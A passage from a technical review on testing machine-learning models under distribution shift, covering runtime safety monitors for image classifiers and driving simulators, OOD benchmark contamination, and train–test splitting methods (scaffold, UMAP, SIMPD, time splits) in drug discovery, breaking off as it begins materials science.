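Ferreira and colleagues generated 79 test sets, mostly from German traffic signs and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They tested three monitors on a small image network called LeNet. ALOOC reconstructs each image and raises an alarm if the reconstruction is poor. Outside-the-Box records the range of the network's internal values during training and flags images that produce values outside it. ODIN rescales the network's confidence in its answer and flags images for which the rescaled confidence is low.

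The main score was the *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FP are the numbers of correct and false alarms, and TN and FN are the numbers of images that the monitor rightly and wrongly let through. A perfect monitor scores 1 and a random one about 0.

No monitor scored above 0.23 on novel classes, and scores on adversarial inputs ranged from −0.23 to 0.19. Ferreira and colleagues concluded that the monitors were no more accurate than a random one. The monitors also made results worse on familiar traffic signs, where false alarms cut the MCC from 0.96 for the classifier alone to between 0.50 and 0.64.

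A few scores were much better than random, but they didn't carry over from one dataset to the other. In heavy snow, ALOOC scored 0.81 on traffic signs and −0.01 on CIFAR-10 images. In heavy fog, it scored −0.28 on the signs and 0.47 on CIFAR-10. The monitor's design and the weather formulas were the same for both datasets, so a good result on one is little evidence of a good result on the other.

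The results for the monitors themselves are less certain. LeNet is very small by current standards, and some alarm thresholds look badly set. In the test that mixed German signs with Belgian ones, ODIN flagged 99% of the familiar images. Ferreira and colleagues had set its threshold at the lowest confidence it gave on training images, which should have let nearly every familiar image through. Something probably went wrong with the threshold, so ODIN's method may be better than its score suggests.

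Setting a monitor's alarm threshold is difficult in general, and generated faults don't solve the problem. In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) tested 24 monitors against nine threats, including blur, brightness, adversarial attacks and novel classes. Thresholds worked best when they were tuned on familiar images plus examples of the threat being tested. Tuning on familiar images plus the eight other threats was no better than tuning on familiar images alone, and it was worse on one of the two main measures. Developers therefore can't expect a threshold tuned on a broad mix of artificial faults to suit an unforeseen fault.

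### Moving the framework to another task

The image stream, the log and the two scores would work for any image classifier with little change. The fault template is harder to adapt to a new domain. Novel classes require a second dataset that shares no classes with the first, and anomalies require knowledge of how the sensor fails, since an ultrasound scanner fails differently from a car's camera.

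The team must also revise the list of safe alterations. Ferreira and colleagues rotated traffic signs as well as CIFAR-10 images, but rotation can change what an arrow on a sign means, just as it can turn a 6 into a 9. For tasks other than classification, the team must also redefine what counts as an error. An object detector can find three of four pedestrians, for example, and the current framework has no rule for partly correct answers.

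### OOD images and errors

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, object to scoring monitors on whether they detect OOD images. Generated images are labelled OOD because of how they were made, but safety depends on whether the classifier gets them wrong. In their brightness example, a network correctly classified 93.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images, 80.4% after a program doubled the brightness, 55.2% at triple brightness and 37.9% at quadruple. It is unclear at which level the images become OOD, and a monitor that rejected every image at double brightness would mostly discard correct answers.

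Suppose a test contains 500 familiar images, of which the classifier gets 25 wrong, and 500 OOD images, of which it gets 200 wrong. A perfect OOD detector flags exactly the 500 OOD images. Its precision at catching errors is 200 / 500 = 40%, and its recall, the share of all errors that it catches, is 200 / 225 = 89%. It throws away 300 correct answers and lets 25 errors through. Now compare it with an invented monitor that flags fewer images:

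| Monitor | OOD images flagged | Familiar images flagged | Errors caught | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect OOD detector | 500 | 0 | 200 | 300 |
| Invented monitor | 220 | 30 | 200 | 50 |

The second monitor catches as many errors as the first and rejects a sixth as many correct answers. It would still score poorly in an OOD detection test because it misses more than half of the OOD images.

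The perfect OOD detector scores lower when the classifier is better. If the classifier got only 50 of the OOD images wrong, the detector's precision would fall to 10% and its recall to 67%, even though it would flag the same images.

To see how much this matters with real networks, Guérin and colleagues used 27 OOD datasets. They paired each of three familiar datasets with three sets of novel classes, three kinds of altered image and three adversarial attacks, and ran every test on two network architectures. They simulated a perfect OOD detector by giving it the OOD labels. Its median recall at catching errors was below 0.93 for novel classes and lower for altered images and attacks. Its precision was 1 for novel classes, by definition, but substantially lower for the others. The order of six real monitors from best to worst also differed between the two ways of scoring.

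They recommend scoring monitors only on the classifier's errors. This is easy for altered images, which keep their original labels, but the score applies to only one classifier, so a team that replaces the classifier has to run the test again. The score can also penalize a monitor for raising an alarm when the classifier was right by luck. If a classifier is right on 55% of very bright images, a car that acts on all its answers will act on a wrong one 45% of the time, yet an error-based score counts more than half of the alarms on those images as mistakes.

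Li and colleagues argue almost the opposite: many OOD detectors measure the classifier's uncertainty rather than whether an input is OOD, and larger models and more data don't remove the mismatch. For a monitor meant to catch errors, uncertainty may be more useful to measure.

### From errors to accidents

Not every error is dangerous, since a car that fails to detect a pedestrian on the pavement may drive past without harm. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) therefore proposed three measures that can be based on either errors or accidents. *Safety gain* is the hazard that a monitor removes, *residual hazard* is the hazard that remains, and *availability cost* is the useful operation lost to alarms.

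The tests of both ways of counting used CARLA, a driving simulator. In each of 53 runs, a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars while a program damaged the images in one of 12 ways, such as adding smoke or sun flare or shifting pixels. An alarm from the monitor stopped the car.

| What they counted | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in single frames | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
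| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

Counted by frame, the monitor caught about three quarters of the errors and raised false alarms on only 6.5% of frames. But it prevented only half of the accidents, and it cut driving time by 80% because a run has 220 frames and the first alarm, even a false one, ends the drive.

In another example from Guerin and colleagues, a drone had to choose an emergency landing site. A false alarm could be dangerous because the monitor might reject the only safe site. They consider it unrealistic to evaluate monitors for safety-critical systems independently of the application. A team can reuse the smoke and sun flare in a new domain, but it has to work out again how much harm a missed error or a false alarm would do there.

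Simulated runs take time, and the number of possible fault combinations grows quickly. *SiMOOD* (Ferreira, Guerin and colleagues, 2023) uses 15 categories of image damage at various intensities, 175 variants in all. These form 175 × 174 = 30,450 ordered pairs of different variants. The order matters because adding noise before blur gives a different picture from adding it afterwards. SiMOOD searches the combinations with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters the most promising candidates, and then applies the selected ones to every frame in CARLA. According to the paper, this finds a set of hazards at least ten times faster.

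Some hazards came from single faults. The car hit a fallen tree that the object detector had missed, and it hit a pedestrian in heavy smoke. Other hazards appeared only when faults were combined. The detector recognised a pedestrian under either of two faults alone but could fail when both occurred, even at lower intensity. A test that applies one corruption at a time, as ImageNet-C does, would miss these failures. The search is designed to find hazards, so the results don't show how often such combinations occur on a road. The experiments also covered only one object detector in variations of one driving scene.

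### Familiar objects in outlier sets

Many collections of supposed outliers contain known classes, so using novel classes instead of altered images doesn't remove the difficulty of deciding which images are OOD. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random images from each of the commonly used outlier sets for ImageNet-1K, the standard 1,000-class version of ImageNet. They found ImageNet objects in 59.5% of the clear cases from Places, 57.0% from Species and 53.4% from SSB-easy. Only two of the 12 sets had less than 5%.

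Sometimes the class names overlap in meaning, as with "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. In other cases the object is there by accident, like an aeroplane in a photograph labelled "sky", and comparing lists of class names can't detect it. The Belgian signs that Ferreira and colleagues used as novel classes may have a similar problem, since Belgium and Germany both use the red octagonal stop sign.

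Mislabelled outliers have a large effect on scores. If 570 of 1,000 "outliers" contain a familiar object, a perfect detector accepts those 570 and the test counts each one as a mistake. Better models are penalised more. One strong network was marked wrong for correctly recognising a pole beside a desert road, while a weaker network that missed the pole was marked correct.

Bitterwolf and colleagues built a replacement called NINCO, with 5,879 images in 64 classes, and checked every image themselves, which included telling elephant seals from sea lions. They argue that this check can't be automated for difficult images, because a program that could do it would also be able to solve the test. Without such a check, a test set can include objects it was meant to exclude. About a fifth of the images in ImageNet-O, which were selected because a classifier gave them confident ImageNet labels, do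 contain ImageNet objects.

Outliers generated by a formula can avoid contamination. Bitterwolf and colleagues made simple synthetic images that look nothing like photographs, to imitate problems such as a camera failure. Many detectors failed on these apparently easy images, including some that did well on natural outliers.

Researchers now use the manually checked sets, but they still use the older ones too. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) includes the manually curated sets NINCO and ImageNet-OOD, the latter with 31,807 images. It also describes ImageNet-O as a valuable benchmark.

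### Searching for blind spots

A clean outlier set with thousands of house numbers can still lack the particular colours and shapes that would fool a detector. Evaluation-via-Generation, a method by Yoon and colleagues, searches for these missing cases.

Yoon and colleagues first trained an image generator on the outlier set, so that any list of 64 numbers produces a new picture of a house number. The search starts from a random list. At each step it changes the list slightly and keeps the change if the detector gives the new picture a lower OOD score. If the score rises by Δ, the search keeps the change with probability e^(−Δ), which helps it escape local minima. After 2,000 steps it returns the picture with the lowest score, which is the one the detector rates as most familiar. They ran 5,000 such searches for each detector.

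With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, six detectors had AUROCs between 0.993 and 0.998 on ordinary house numbers, so the standard test could hardly separate them. On the images from the search, their AUROCs ranged from 0.169 to 0.893. One detector confidently accepted pink and cyan images. Images that fooled one detector often did not fool a detector of a different type, so a fixed set of these images would be less useful than a new search for each detector.

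These scores describe the worst pictures the search could find and don't estimate performance in use. The generator sometimes produced meaningless noise, which the team kept because noise isn't in CIFAR-10 either. Yoon and colleagues suggest extending the method to audio and robot collisions. For each new domain, people would have to choose an outlier collection, clean it, and train another generator. Training took a day on two graphics processors for these small images. If the generator had learned from a contaminated set like Places, the search would tend to pick pictures with familiar objects, because a good detector gives those low OOD scores.

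### Testing monitors in 2026

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) combines many of these ideas in a test on aircraft landing. The model has to find the runway in each image, and an image counts as an error if the model misses the runway or draws an inaccurate or spurious box. One monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and angle are within the system's specified limits. An input monitor compares brightness, saturation and two other image properties with the training data. A third monitor checks the model's internal values.

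They tested the last two on 2,212 ordinary test images and on versions of them with five ImageNet-C corruptions at three severities. The figures below are percentages of all images.

| Test images | Model wrong | Input monitor: errors caught | Input monitor: correct answers lost | Internal monitor: errors caught | Internal monitor: correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20.2 | 4.1 | 15.0 | 4.0 | 6.6 |
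| Mild noise | 31.9 | 31.9 | 67.9 | 3.9 | 11.4 |
| Medium frosted-glass blur | 38.6 | 6.0 | 13.4 | 6.2 | 10.8 |

On mild noise, the input monitor caught every error, but only because it rejected almost every image. On ordinary images, the two monitors caught about the same number of errors, but the internal monitor rejected less than half as many correct answers as the input monitor. A team that tested only with noise could easily pick the input monitor without realising how many correct answers it rejects on ordinary images.

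Dario and colleagues consider frequent rejection of corrupted images acceptable because such images are rare in practice. But if they are rare, performance on ordinary images should count for more when choosing monitors. On ordinary images, the three monitors combined caught about half of the errors and unnecessarily rejected another 31% of all images, which the team considers insufficient for safety-critical use. The comparison also does not establish whether its results predict performance on real images. The dataset includes real landing footage, but they left it out because they had trained the model only on synthetic images.

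Other recent tests judge a monitor by what the vehicle does. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) describes a program that corrects a car's perception while the car drives. The researchers first ran 54 CARLA scenarios with perfect information from the simulator. All ended safely, which shows that the driving software was safe when perception was right. With the learned perception system, 45 ended in a collision or with the car leaving its lane. The correction prevented 33 of these failures and caused none in the nine safe scenarios. In the 12 remaining failures, the perception errors fell outside the range the researchers had estimated from data, so the correction's safety guarantee no longer applied.

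*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tests monitors for driving models that write out their reasoning before choosing a path. The monitors flag cases where the reasoning and the path disagree. The test uses 117 hazardous or unusual simulated scenes, and a separate label records whether following the path would create a hazard. The test therefore doesn't automatically count a disagreement as dangerous, which avoids the mistake of treating every OOD image as an error.

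## Drug discovery test sets made by dividing existing records

Few changes to a molecule are as sure to leave the correct label intact as adding fog to a photograph. Exchanging one atom for another often changes a compound's effect very little but occasionally changes it drastically, and only a laboratory experiment can show which. Drug discovery researchers can avoid this problem by dividing records of completed experiments into training and test sets. The molecules and their labels are then all real, and only the choice of which records go into each set is artificial.

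The usual task is to predict whether a compound acts strongly on a particular protein, its *target*. Laboratories measure this with an *assay*, an experiment that follows a fixed procedure. Many assays yield an IC50, the concentration at which the compound halves the target's activity, so a lower IC50 means a more potent compound. Chemists often use a logarithmic scale, pIC50 = −log₁₀(IC50 in moles per litre). A compound with an IC50 of 1 micromolar has a pIC50 of 6, and one with an IC50 of 10 nanomolar, a hundred times more potent, has a pIC50 of 8. A model that predicts these values well lets a company search a huge collection of compounds by computer and test only the most promising ones.

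### DrugOOD

Real measurements can still make bad labels. Somebody may have copied a unit wrongly, the compound may have acted on a different protein from the intended one, or the laboratory may have recorded only that the IC50 was above the highest concentration it tried. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *DrugOOD*, therefore published a program that both cleans the records and divides them. It works on ChEMBL, a public database that curators compile mainly from journal articles. ChEMBL then held over 2.1 million compounds and 18.6 million measurements. The user describes the desired test set in a configuration file, and the program builds it in five steps:

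1. *Noise filtering.* The program keeps only records that meet one of three standards. Under the strictest, "core", an assay must cover between 50 and 3,000 molecules and a single, confidently identified protein, and its values can't be mere bounds such as "above 10 micromolar". The upper limit is there because very large assays often come from fast automated screens with noisy results. For IC50, the core standard leaves 95,236 molecules and the loosest leaves 568,556.
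2. *Uncertain and repeated values.* Where the looser standards let bounds through, the program shifts them tenfold, so "above 10 micromolar" becomes 100 micromolar. It averages repeated measurements.
3. *Activity threshold.* The program labels each compound active or inactive. The dividing line is the median of the dataset if that lies between 4 and 6 on the logarithmic scale, and otherwise 5.
4. *Grouping.* It sorts the records into groups, which Ji and colleagues call domains, by assay, molecular scaffold (the core structure of a molecule), size, protein or protein family.
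5. *The split.* It puts the groups in order and cuts the list, so that about 60% of the records go into training, 20% into an OOD set for tuning and 20% into the OOD test. It then sets aside part of the training groups as an in-distribution test.

In the core IC50 dataset split by assay, for example, a model is trained on 34,179 molecules from the 311 largest assays. It is then tested separately on 11,683 other molecules from the same assays and on 19,302 molecules from the smallest assays, which average 28 molecules each.

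Ji and colleagues released 96 ready-made datasets. Models that receive only the compound can use three groupings (assay, scaffold and size), and models that also receive the protein can use all five. With three noise standards and four types of measurement, this makes (3 + 5) × 3 × 4 = 96. The scores below are AUROCs on core IC50 data, on a scale of 0 to 100. AUROC here is the probability that a model ranks a random active compound above a random inactive one.

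| Grouping | What a group has in common | In-distribution score | OOD score | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assay | Experiment | 89.6 | 72.0 | 17.6 |
| Scaffold | Core structure | 87.2 | 69.5 | 17.6 |
| Size | Number of atoms | 92.4 | 67.5 | 24.9 |
| Protein | Target | 90.7 | 68.9 | 21.8 |
| Protein family | Family of targets | 89.9 | 72.2 | 17.7 |

Five training methods designed for distribution shift brought no clear improvement over ordinary training.

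Ji and colleagues suggest that such drops give a realistic estimate of what a model loses on new data, but they didn't compare them with results on compounds that chemists made later. The drops also have several causes. The models in the assay row receive only the compound, not the protein it was tested on, which often differs between assays. Two nearly identical compounds can therefore have different right answers. This is concept shift, and a better model couldn't eliminate all of the drop it causes. In the scaffold split, the test molecules have unfamiliar cores, but they also tend to be smaller because the program orders scaffolds by molecular size.

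A smaller drop between in-distribution and OOD scores doesn't necessarily mean a more robust model. With the loosest noise standard, the drop for protein families is only 10.6 points, because the in-distribution score is 79.2, compared with 89.9 for core data. The OOD score is also lower, by 3.6 points.

### Where the chemistry sits

Changing one word in DrugOOD's configuration file switches it from IC50 to another type of measurement, and changing a few words switches it from dividing records by assay to dividing them by scaffold, so the program is very portable within ChEMBL. But the file works only because chemists have already made many decisions, including that IC50 values can't be mixed with EC50 values (another measure of potency), that nanomolar and micromolar values can be converted but many other recorded units can't, and that 3,000 molecules is a sensible limit for an assay. Ji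 and colleagues made the settings adjustable partly because experts often disagree about them, for instance about how potent a molecule must be to count as "active".

Dividing the records requires chemical knowledge only to compute their group labels. Pat Walters' blog post *Some Thoughts on Splitting Chemical Datasets* (Practical Cheminformatics, 2024) shows that a general-purpose function can do the rest. The function takes a list of records and a list of group labels, and keeps all members of a group on the same side of the split. It could also split materials by chemical element.

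A scaffold split usually applies a rule by Bemis and Murcko, which repeatedly removes every atom attached to only one other atom until no such atoms remain. This removes side chains and leaves the rings and the links between them, which form the *scaffold*. A molecule without rings has no atoms left, so all such molecules share one empty scaffold.

This definition fits the way chemists work, since they often keep a core and vary what is attached to it. But two molecules either have an identical scaffold or they don't, however similar they are otherwise, as noted in *Dataset splits*, from the documentation of the software package scikit-fingerprints. The rule also gives no proper scaffold for salts, which consist of separate parts. A program will still assign salts to a group, so the user gets no warning that the label means little.

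### Scaffold splits can be too easy

Researchers adopted scaffold splits because random splits put molecules that closely resemble the training molecules in the test set. They usually measure how similar two molecules are by comparing their *fingerprints*, which are lists of the small substructures in each molecule. The *Tanimoto similarity* is the number of substructures two molecules share divided by the number that occur in at least one of them. If two molecules share 30 substructures and each has 10 of its own, their similarity is 30 / 50 = 0.6.

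Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Generalization of Drug Target Affinity Prediction Algorithms*, randomly split 4,361 compounds measured on EGFR, a protein involved in cancer. Of the 873 test compounds, only 16 had a similarity below one third to every training compound. The best of five models had an average error of 0.60 on a logarithmic scale, or a factor of four in concentration. Its error on the 16 unfamiliar compounds was 1.30, or a factor of 20, but they were too few to affect the overall score.

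A scaffold split removes some of these relatives but leaves many. Guo, Hernandez-Hernandez and Ballester (2025), in *UMAP-based clustering split for rigorous evaluation of AI models for virtual screening*, found that the two most frequent scaffolds among molecules tested on one line of cancer cells were benzene and pyridine. Both are six-atom rings, and pyridine has a nitrogen where benzene has a carbon. A scaffold split can therefore place benzene compounds in the training set and their otherwise identical pyridine counterparts in the test set, where they count as new chemistry.

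Guo and colleagues illustrate this with vorinostat and pyroxamide, which differ in this way. On one target, their pIC50 values are 7.43 and 7.70, so either value would closely predict the other. On another, the values are 6.74 and 5.85, an almost eightfold difference in potency. Most such pairs probably do make the test easier, but one compound's potency doesn't always predict the other's.

The broader evidence comes from 33,118 molecules and 60 cancer cell lines. Guo and colleagues split the molecules in four ways and measured how similar each test molecule was to its nearest training molecule:

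| Split | Average similarity to the nearest training molecule |
|---|---|
| Random | 0.717 |
| Scaffold | 0.625 |
| Butina | 0.417 |
| UMAP | 0.375 |

A Butina split groups molecules with similar fingerprints and keeps each group together. A UMAP split first compresses each fingerprint into a few numbers, which tends to keep similar molecules close, and then forms groups. By this measure, a scaffold split is much closer to a random split than to a Butina or UMAP split.

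The choice of split also changed which model looked best. Under a random split of the breast cancer cell data, 97 of the 100 compounds ranked highest by a random forest (a set of decision trees) were active, compared with 94 for GEM, a larger neural network. Under the UMAP split, the random forest had 43 and GEM had 67. Guo and colleagues recommend the UMAP split as more realistic, meaning that its test molecules differ from the training molecules about as much as those in large commercial libraries do. They had no results from a search of such a library, so they couldn't check whether GEM would have found more active compounds there.

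On the Practical Cheminformatics blog, Walters agrees that scaffold splits are too optimistic. He prefers Butina splits to grouping molecules by compressed fingerprints, because compression loses some of the information about how similar molecules are and the groups can be very uneven in size. In the experiment by Guo and colleagues, the groups ranged from 1,801 to 7,620 molecules. In Walters's comparison on a solubility dataset, scores under scaffold and random splits did not differ significantly.

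The effect of a scaffold split also depends on what the model has to predict. *When Three-Dimensional Conformer Ensembles Improve Molecular Property Prediction Beyond Two-Dimensional Fingerprints* (2026) compared scaffold and random splits on three standard datasets, using the same rule and code each time. The scaffold split raised a model's error by 83% for the energy released when a molecule dissolves in water, by 38% for solubility, and by only 4% for how much more readily a molecule dissolves in fat than in water. The paper suggests that this last property depends mostly on small local parts of a molecule, which recur across scaffolds.

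Reimer, Do and Green (2026), in *Chemical space separation*, argue that judging a split's difficulty by how badly models do on it is circular, because a model that generalised perfectly would make every split look easy. They instead measured the similarity between training and test molecules directly, and found that in three of eight datasets neither scaffold nor UMAP splits were consistently harder than random ones. However, their measure averages over all pairs of training and test molecules. Zhang and colleagues reject such averages because most training molecules are unlike any given test molecule, so the presence of one near-copy hardly changes the average. Since a near-copy makes a test item easy, the result for these three datasets may reflect the measure more than the splits.

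### Imitating a drug project

Companies want to know how a model trained on today's compounds will perform on those their chemists make next, and testing on dissimilar compounds only approximates this. A *time split* tests it directly by training on earlier compounds and testing on later ones. Public datasets often lack the dates needed for this. ChEMBL records when papers were published, but papers by different groups don't form a single project in which chemists use earlier results to design each new compound.

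Landrum, Beckers and colleagues (2023), in *SIMPD*, tried to generate the missing time split. They started with private data from 138 finished or discontinued projects at the drug company Novartis. The projects covered 157,885 compounds and lasted 5.7 years on average. For each project, they compared the first 80% of the compounds with the last 20% on 418 calculated properties. They then picked by hand four of the properties that shifted most consistently. The later compounds were harder to synthesise in 88% of the projects, had fewer benzene rings for their size in 81%, and were larger and had more polar surface in about three quarters.

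The later compounds also resembled one another more than they resembled the earlier ones. Landrum and colleagues measure this with two curves. G(t) is the share of test compounds that have another test compound within distance t, and F′(t) is the share that have a training compound within distance t. They sum each curve over 100 values of t between 0 and 1. The sum is roughly 100 × (1 − the average distance to the nearest neighbour), so a sum of 70 means an average distance of about 0.3.

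These findings supply the eight objectives that a simulated split should meet:

| Property | Objective |
|---|---|
| Difficulty of synthesis (median score) | 0.28 higher in the test part |
| Atoms other than hydrogen (median) | 3.1 more in the test part |
| Polar surface area (median) | 13.2 higher in the test part |
| Benzene rings per 1,000 such atoms (median) | 8.8 fewer in the test part |
| Share of active compounds in training | Same as in the real time split |
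| Share of active compounds in the test | Same as in the real time split |
| Sum of G minus sum of F′ | Between 10 and 30 |
| Sum of G | Above 70 |

The last two mean that a test compound's nearest neighbor in the test set is on average less than 0.3 away, and its nearest neighbor in the training set is 0.1 to 0.3 farther away than that.

A dataset of 1,000 compounds has too many possible splits to try them all, so SIMPD searches with a genetic algorithm, as SiMOOD did for combinations of image faults. It starts with 500 candidate splits, each made by putting whole clusters of similar compounds into the test set until it holds 20% of the data. In each of 300 generations, it recombines candidates, swaps some compounds between the training and test sets, and favours the splits that come closest to the objectives. It also requires the test compounds to stay reasonably clustered.

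The search ends with up to 500 splits, none of which beats another on every objective. To choose one, SIMPD computes

score = Σ wⱼ × e^(−xⱼ)

where xⱼ is how far the split misses objective j, on a common scale, and wⱼ is a weight. The difference between G and F′ has a weight of 10, the sum of G has 5, and the other six have 1 each. Landrum and colleagues chose these weights because they believed that similarity within and between the two parts is the essential feature of a real time split.

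They then trained random forests on the 138 Novartis datasets under four kinds of split and compared the AUROCs with those from the actual time splits. Random splits were generally too optimistic. SIMPD splits were also too optimistic, but they usually came closer to the time splits than random splits did, and they predicted the time-split results best overall. *Neighbour splits*, which put the compounds with the fewest close relatives into the test set, tended to be too pessimistic, though for some projects even they gave too high a score.

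This is direct evidence of predictive validity, which DrugOOD lacks, but the comparison favours SIMPD in two ways. Landrum and colleagues took the general objectives from the same 138 projects they tested the method on. They also gave SIMPD the true share of active compounds before and after each project's real time split, which a user with undated data wouldn't know. When they applied SIMPD to 99 public datasets from ChEMBL, they replaced both shares with a typical increase of 11 percentage points. SIMPD splits of these datasets generally gave lower scores than random splits, but without real project dates nobody could tell whether those scores were closer to what a real time split would give.

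Landrum and colleagues found that averaging the scores from random and neighbour splits came closer to the score from the actual time split than either score did alone. They didn't pursue this because it has no statistical justification, but anyone who wants only an estimate of the time-split score might reasonably prefer this much simpler method to a genetic algorithm with eight objectives.

SIMPD's assumptions also limit which assays it suits. Landrum and colleagues built it for assays that measure potency within a single project, where chemists deliberately make each round of compounds better than the last. They left out *service assays*, which measure general properties such as solubility for many projects at once, because the results don't show the same strong trends over time. A team could run SIMPD on solubility data without changing the code, but the search would impose stronger trends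 than such data has. The method therefore doesn't carry over to every assay even within drug discovery, and its target values for potency reflect one company's practices.

### Fourteen datasets and the passage of time

Almendra and Falcao (2026), in *Validation Strategy Dominates Model Choice in Chronological QSAR Evaluation*, asked whether random splits overestimate performance because test compounds have close chemical relatives in the training set or because chemistry changes over time. They used ChEMBL data on 14 human proteins and 43,573 compounds, and called a compound active if it worked at 100 nanomolar or less. For each protein, they trained models on a random 80% of the compounds and, separately, on the compounds published earlier. They chose the best of four model types by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the training data and checks on the rest.

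They then varied the test compounds. In two conditions they removed every test compound with a Tanimoto similarity of 0.6 or more to any training compound. This made the test sets much smaller, so they added a control that discarded random compounds until the test set was the same size as the filtered one. The score is the Matthews correlation coefficient, as in the tests of safety monitors.

| Test compounds | Typical similarity to the nearest training compound | Mean Matthews correlation |
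|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.750 | 0.72 |
| Random, cut to the size of the filtered set | 0.753 | 0.73 |
| Random, close relatives removed | 0.465 | 0.48 |
| Later years | 0.287 | 0.19 |
| Later years, close relatives removed | 0.280 | 0.15 |

The control shows that the fall from 0.72 to 0.48 comes from removing the close relatives, not from having fewer compounds. For EGFR, the filter removed 2,071 of the 2,382 random test compounds, so most of them were variations on known molecules.

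Models did much worse still on the later years, scoring an average of 0.53 lower than on the random test (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 0.64). Leaving out any one protein hardly changed this average. Cross-validation didn't reveal this drop, predicting 0.73 for the models that went on to score 0.19. Random forests, support vector machines, boosted trees and neural networks all scored much lower, so switching between them wouldn't have helped.

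Almendra and Falcao conclude that structural novelty alone doesn't explain the loss over time. That may be true, but the middle column of the table weakens their argument. After filtering, the typical similarity to the nearest training compound was 0.465 for the random test compounds and 0.287 for the later ones. The later compounds were therefore much more novel in structure, which could account for some of the difference between 0.48 and 0.19. Their novelty also explains why filtering the later years changed so little. For EGFR, the filter removed only 320 of 2,910 compounds, because few had close relatives in the training set.

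The random and yearly tests also use models with different training sets, so the performance loss between them doesn't come from the test compounds alone. The proportion of active compounds can also change sharply, and for one serotonin receptor it fell from 53% in the earlier compounds to 8% in the later ones. Almendra and Falcao found no sign that proteins with larger changes in this proportion had larger losses, though 14 proteins are few for such a check.

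Publication year is also a poor guide to when a compound was made. A compound may appear in print years after a laboratory made it, and the next paper on the same protein may come from another group with a different chemical idea. This probably explains why splitting by time appears so much harder here than at Novartis. SIMPD's objectives imply an average similarity of at least about 0.4 between a later compound and its nearest earlier relative, if distance is one minus similarity, whereas the later ChEMBL compounds had a typical value of 0.287. A score of 0.19 is a reasonable warning for a team making predictions about other laboratories' future compounds, but probably too pessimistic for a team ranking the next variations on its own.

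### How strict a split should be

A split can also be too hard. *A Systematic Survey and Benchmark of Deep Learning for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) cites early work by Sheridan, who found that splits with very dissimilar parts give overly pessimistic estimates and that time splits are the most realistic. Overly pessimistic estimates may lead a team to reject a model that would have helped it. *Machine Learning for RNA-Targeting Drug Design* makes the same point about RNA molecules. If a model will only be used on molecules similar to its training data, a test that excludes similar molecules is needlessly severe.

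The scaffold split may be a reasonable compromise for some purposes. *Analyzing Learned Molecular Representations for Property Prediction* (2019) compared it with time splits on private data from Amgen and Novartis and on a public collection. On average, scaffold splits gave scores closer to those from time splits than random splits did. A scaffold split can still make the test too easy, since it leaves many near-copies of training molecules in the test set.

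A program can also make the split as strict as the user asks. Zhang and colleagues treated the split as an optimisation problem. The user states how many test compounds should fall into each range of similarity to the training part, and the program searches for a split that comes close. For the protein BACE1, a random split put only 10 of the 928 test compounds in the lowest third of the similarity scale. The program increased this to 309, which raised one model's average error from 0.48 to 0.73. The hard part is still left to the user, who has to know how similar future compounds will be.

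Crucitti and Mosquera Orgueira (2026) provide the best check on strictness in *Train–test splits matter more for evaluation than for performance*. They used 15 datasets from the drug company Merck, each paired with compounds that Merck tested later. Five of the datasets concern how the body absorbs and processes compounds, a kind of general property that SIMPD leaves out. The researchers divided the earlier compounds in 15 ways, trained the same type of model each time, and compared its score on the generated test with its score on the later compounds. The score was the Spearman correlation between predicted and measured values.

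Every method overstated the correlation. The best ones, which sorted the compounds into ten clusters and put whole clusters into the test set, overstated it by a median of about 0.02. The worst, SPXY, overstated it by about 0.22. SPXY spreads the training compounds as widely as possible, so the test compounds tend to lie between them and are easy to predict. Random splits fell between the cluster splits and SPXY. The cluster splits need only a numerical description of each molecule, with no knowledge of scaffolds or of how projects develop, so they would be easy to apply to other kinds of data.

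The cluster splits had a small median error, but they aren't dependable for a single dataset, since their estimates were off by more than 0.10 in one direction or the other for 7 of the 15. They were also no better for choosing a model. When Crucitti and Mosquera Orgueira used each split to choose among five types of model, SPXY was among the best at finding the one that did best on the later compounds, and one of the cluster splits came last. The differences were too small to be statistically significant, but they don't support Guo and colleagues' reason for preferring GEM, the assumption that harder tests lead to better choices of model. The comparison left out scaffold splits, which researchers argue about most, because Merck had released its data without the molecular structures needed to compute them.

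## Splits by category and splits by distance in materials science and text

A program can put a whole category of records in the test set without making the test very different from the training data. Scaffold splits have this problem because molecules with different scaffolds can be nearly identical. Materials scientists face it on a larger scale. To test whether a model works on new kinds of material, they might train it without any magnesium compounds and then test it on those. A program can produce hundreds of such tests from just a database and the periodic table, but someone still has to check whether the test materials differ much from the training materials.

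### Leaving out one element at a time

In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (2024), Li, Rubungo and colleagues built over 700 tests from three databases: JARVIS (76,000 entries), Materials Project (146,000) and OQMD (about a million). In each test, the materials in one category form the test set and the model trains on the rest. A category can be all materials that contain a particular element, contain any element from a particular row (*period*) or column (*group*) of the periodic table, or share a class of crystal symmetry. Li and colleagues skipped categories with fewer than 200 materials. The correct answers come from the databases, which hold the results of quantum-mechanical calculations, not laboratory measurements.

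The main task was to predict *formation energy*, the energy per atom that a compound absorbs or releases when it forms from its pure elements. The main score was

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

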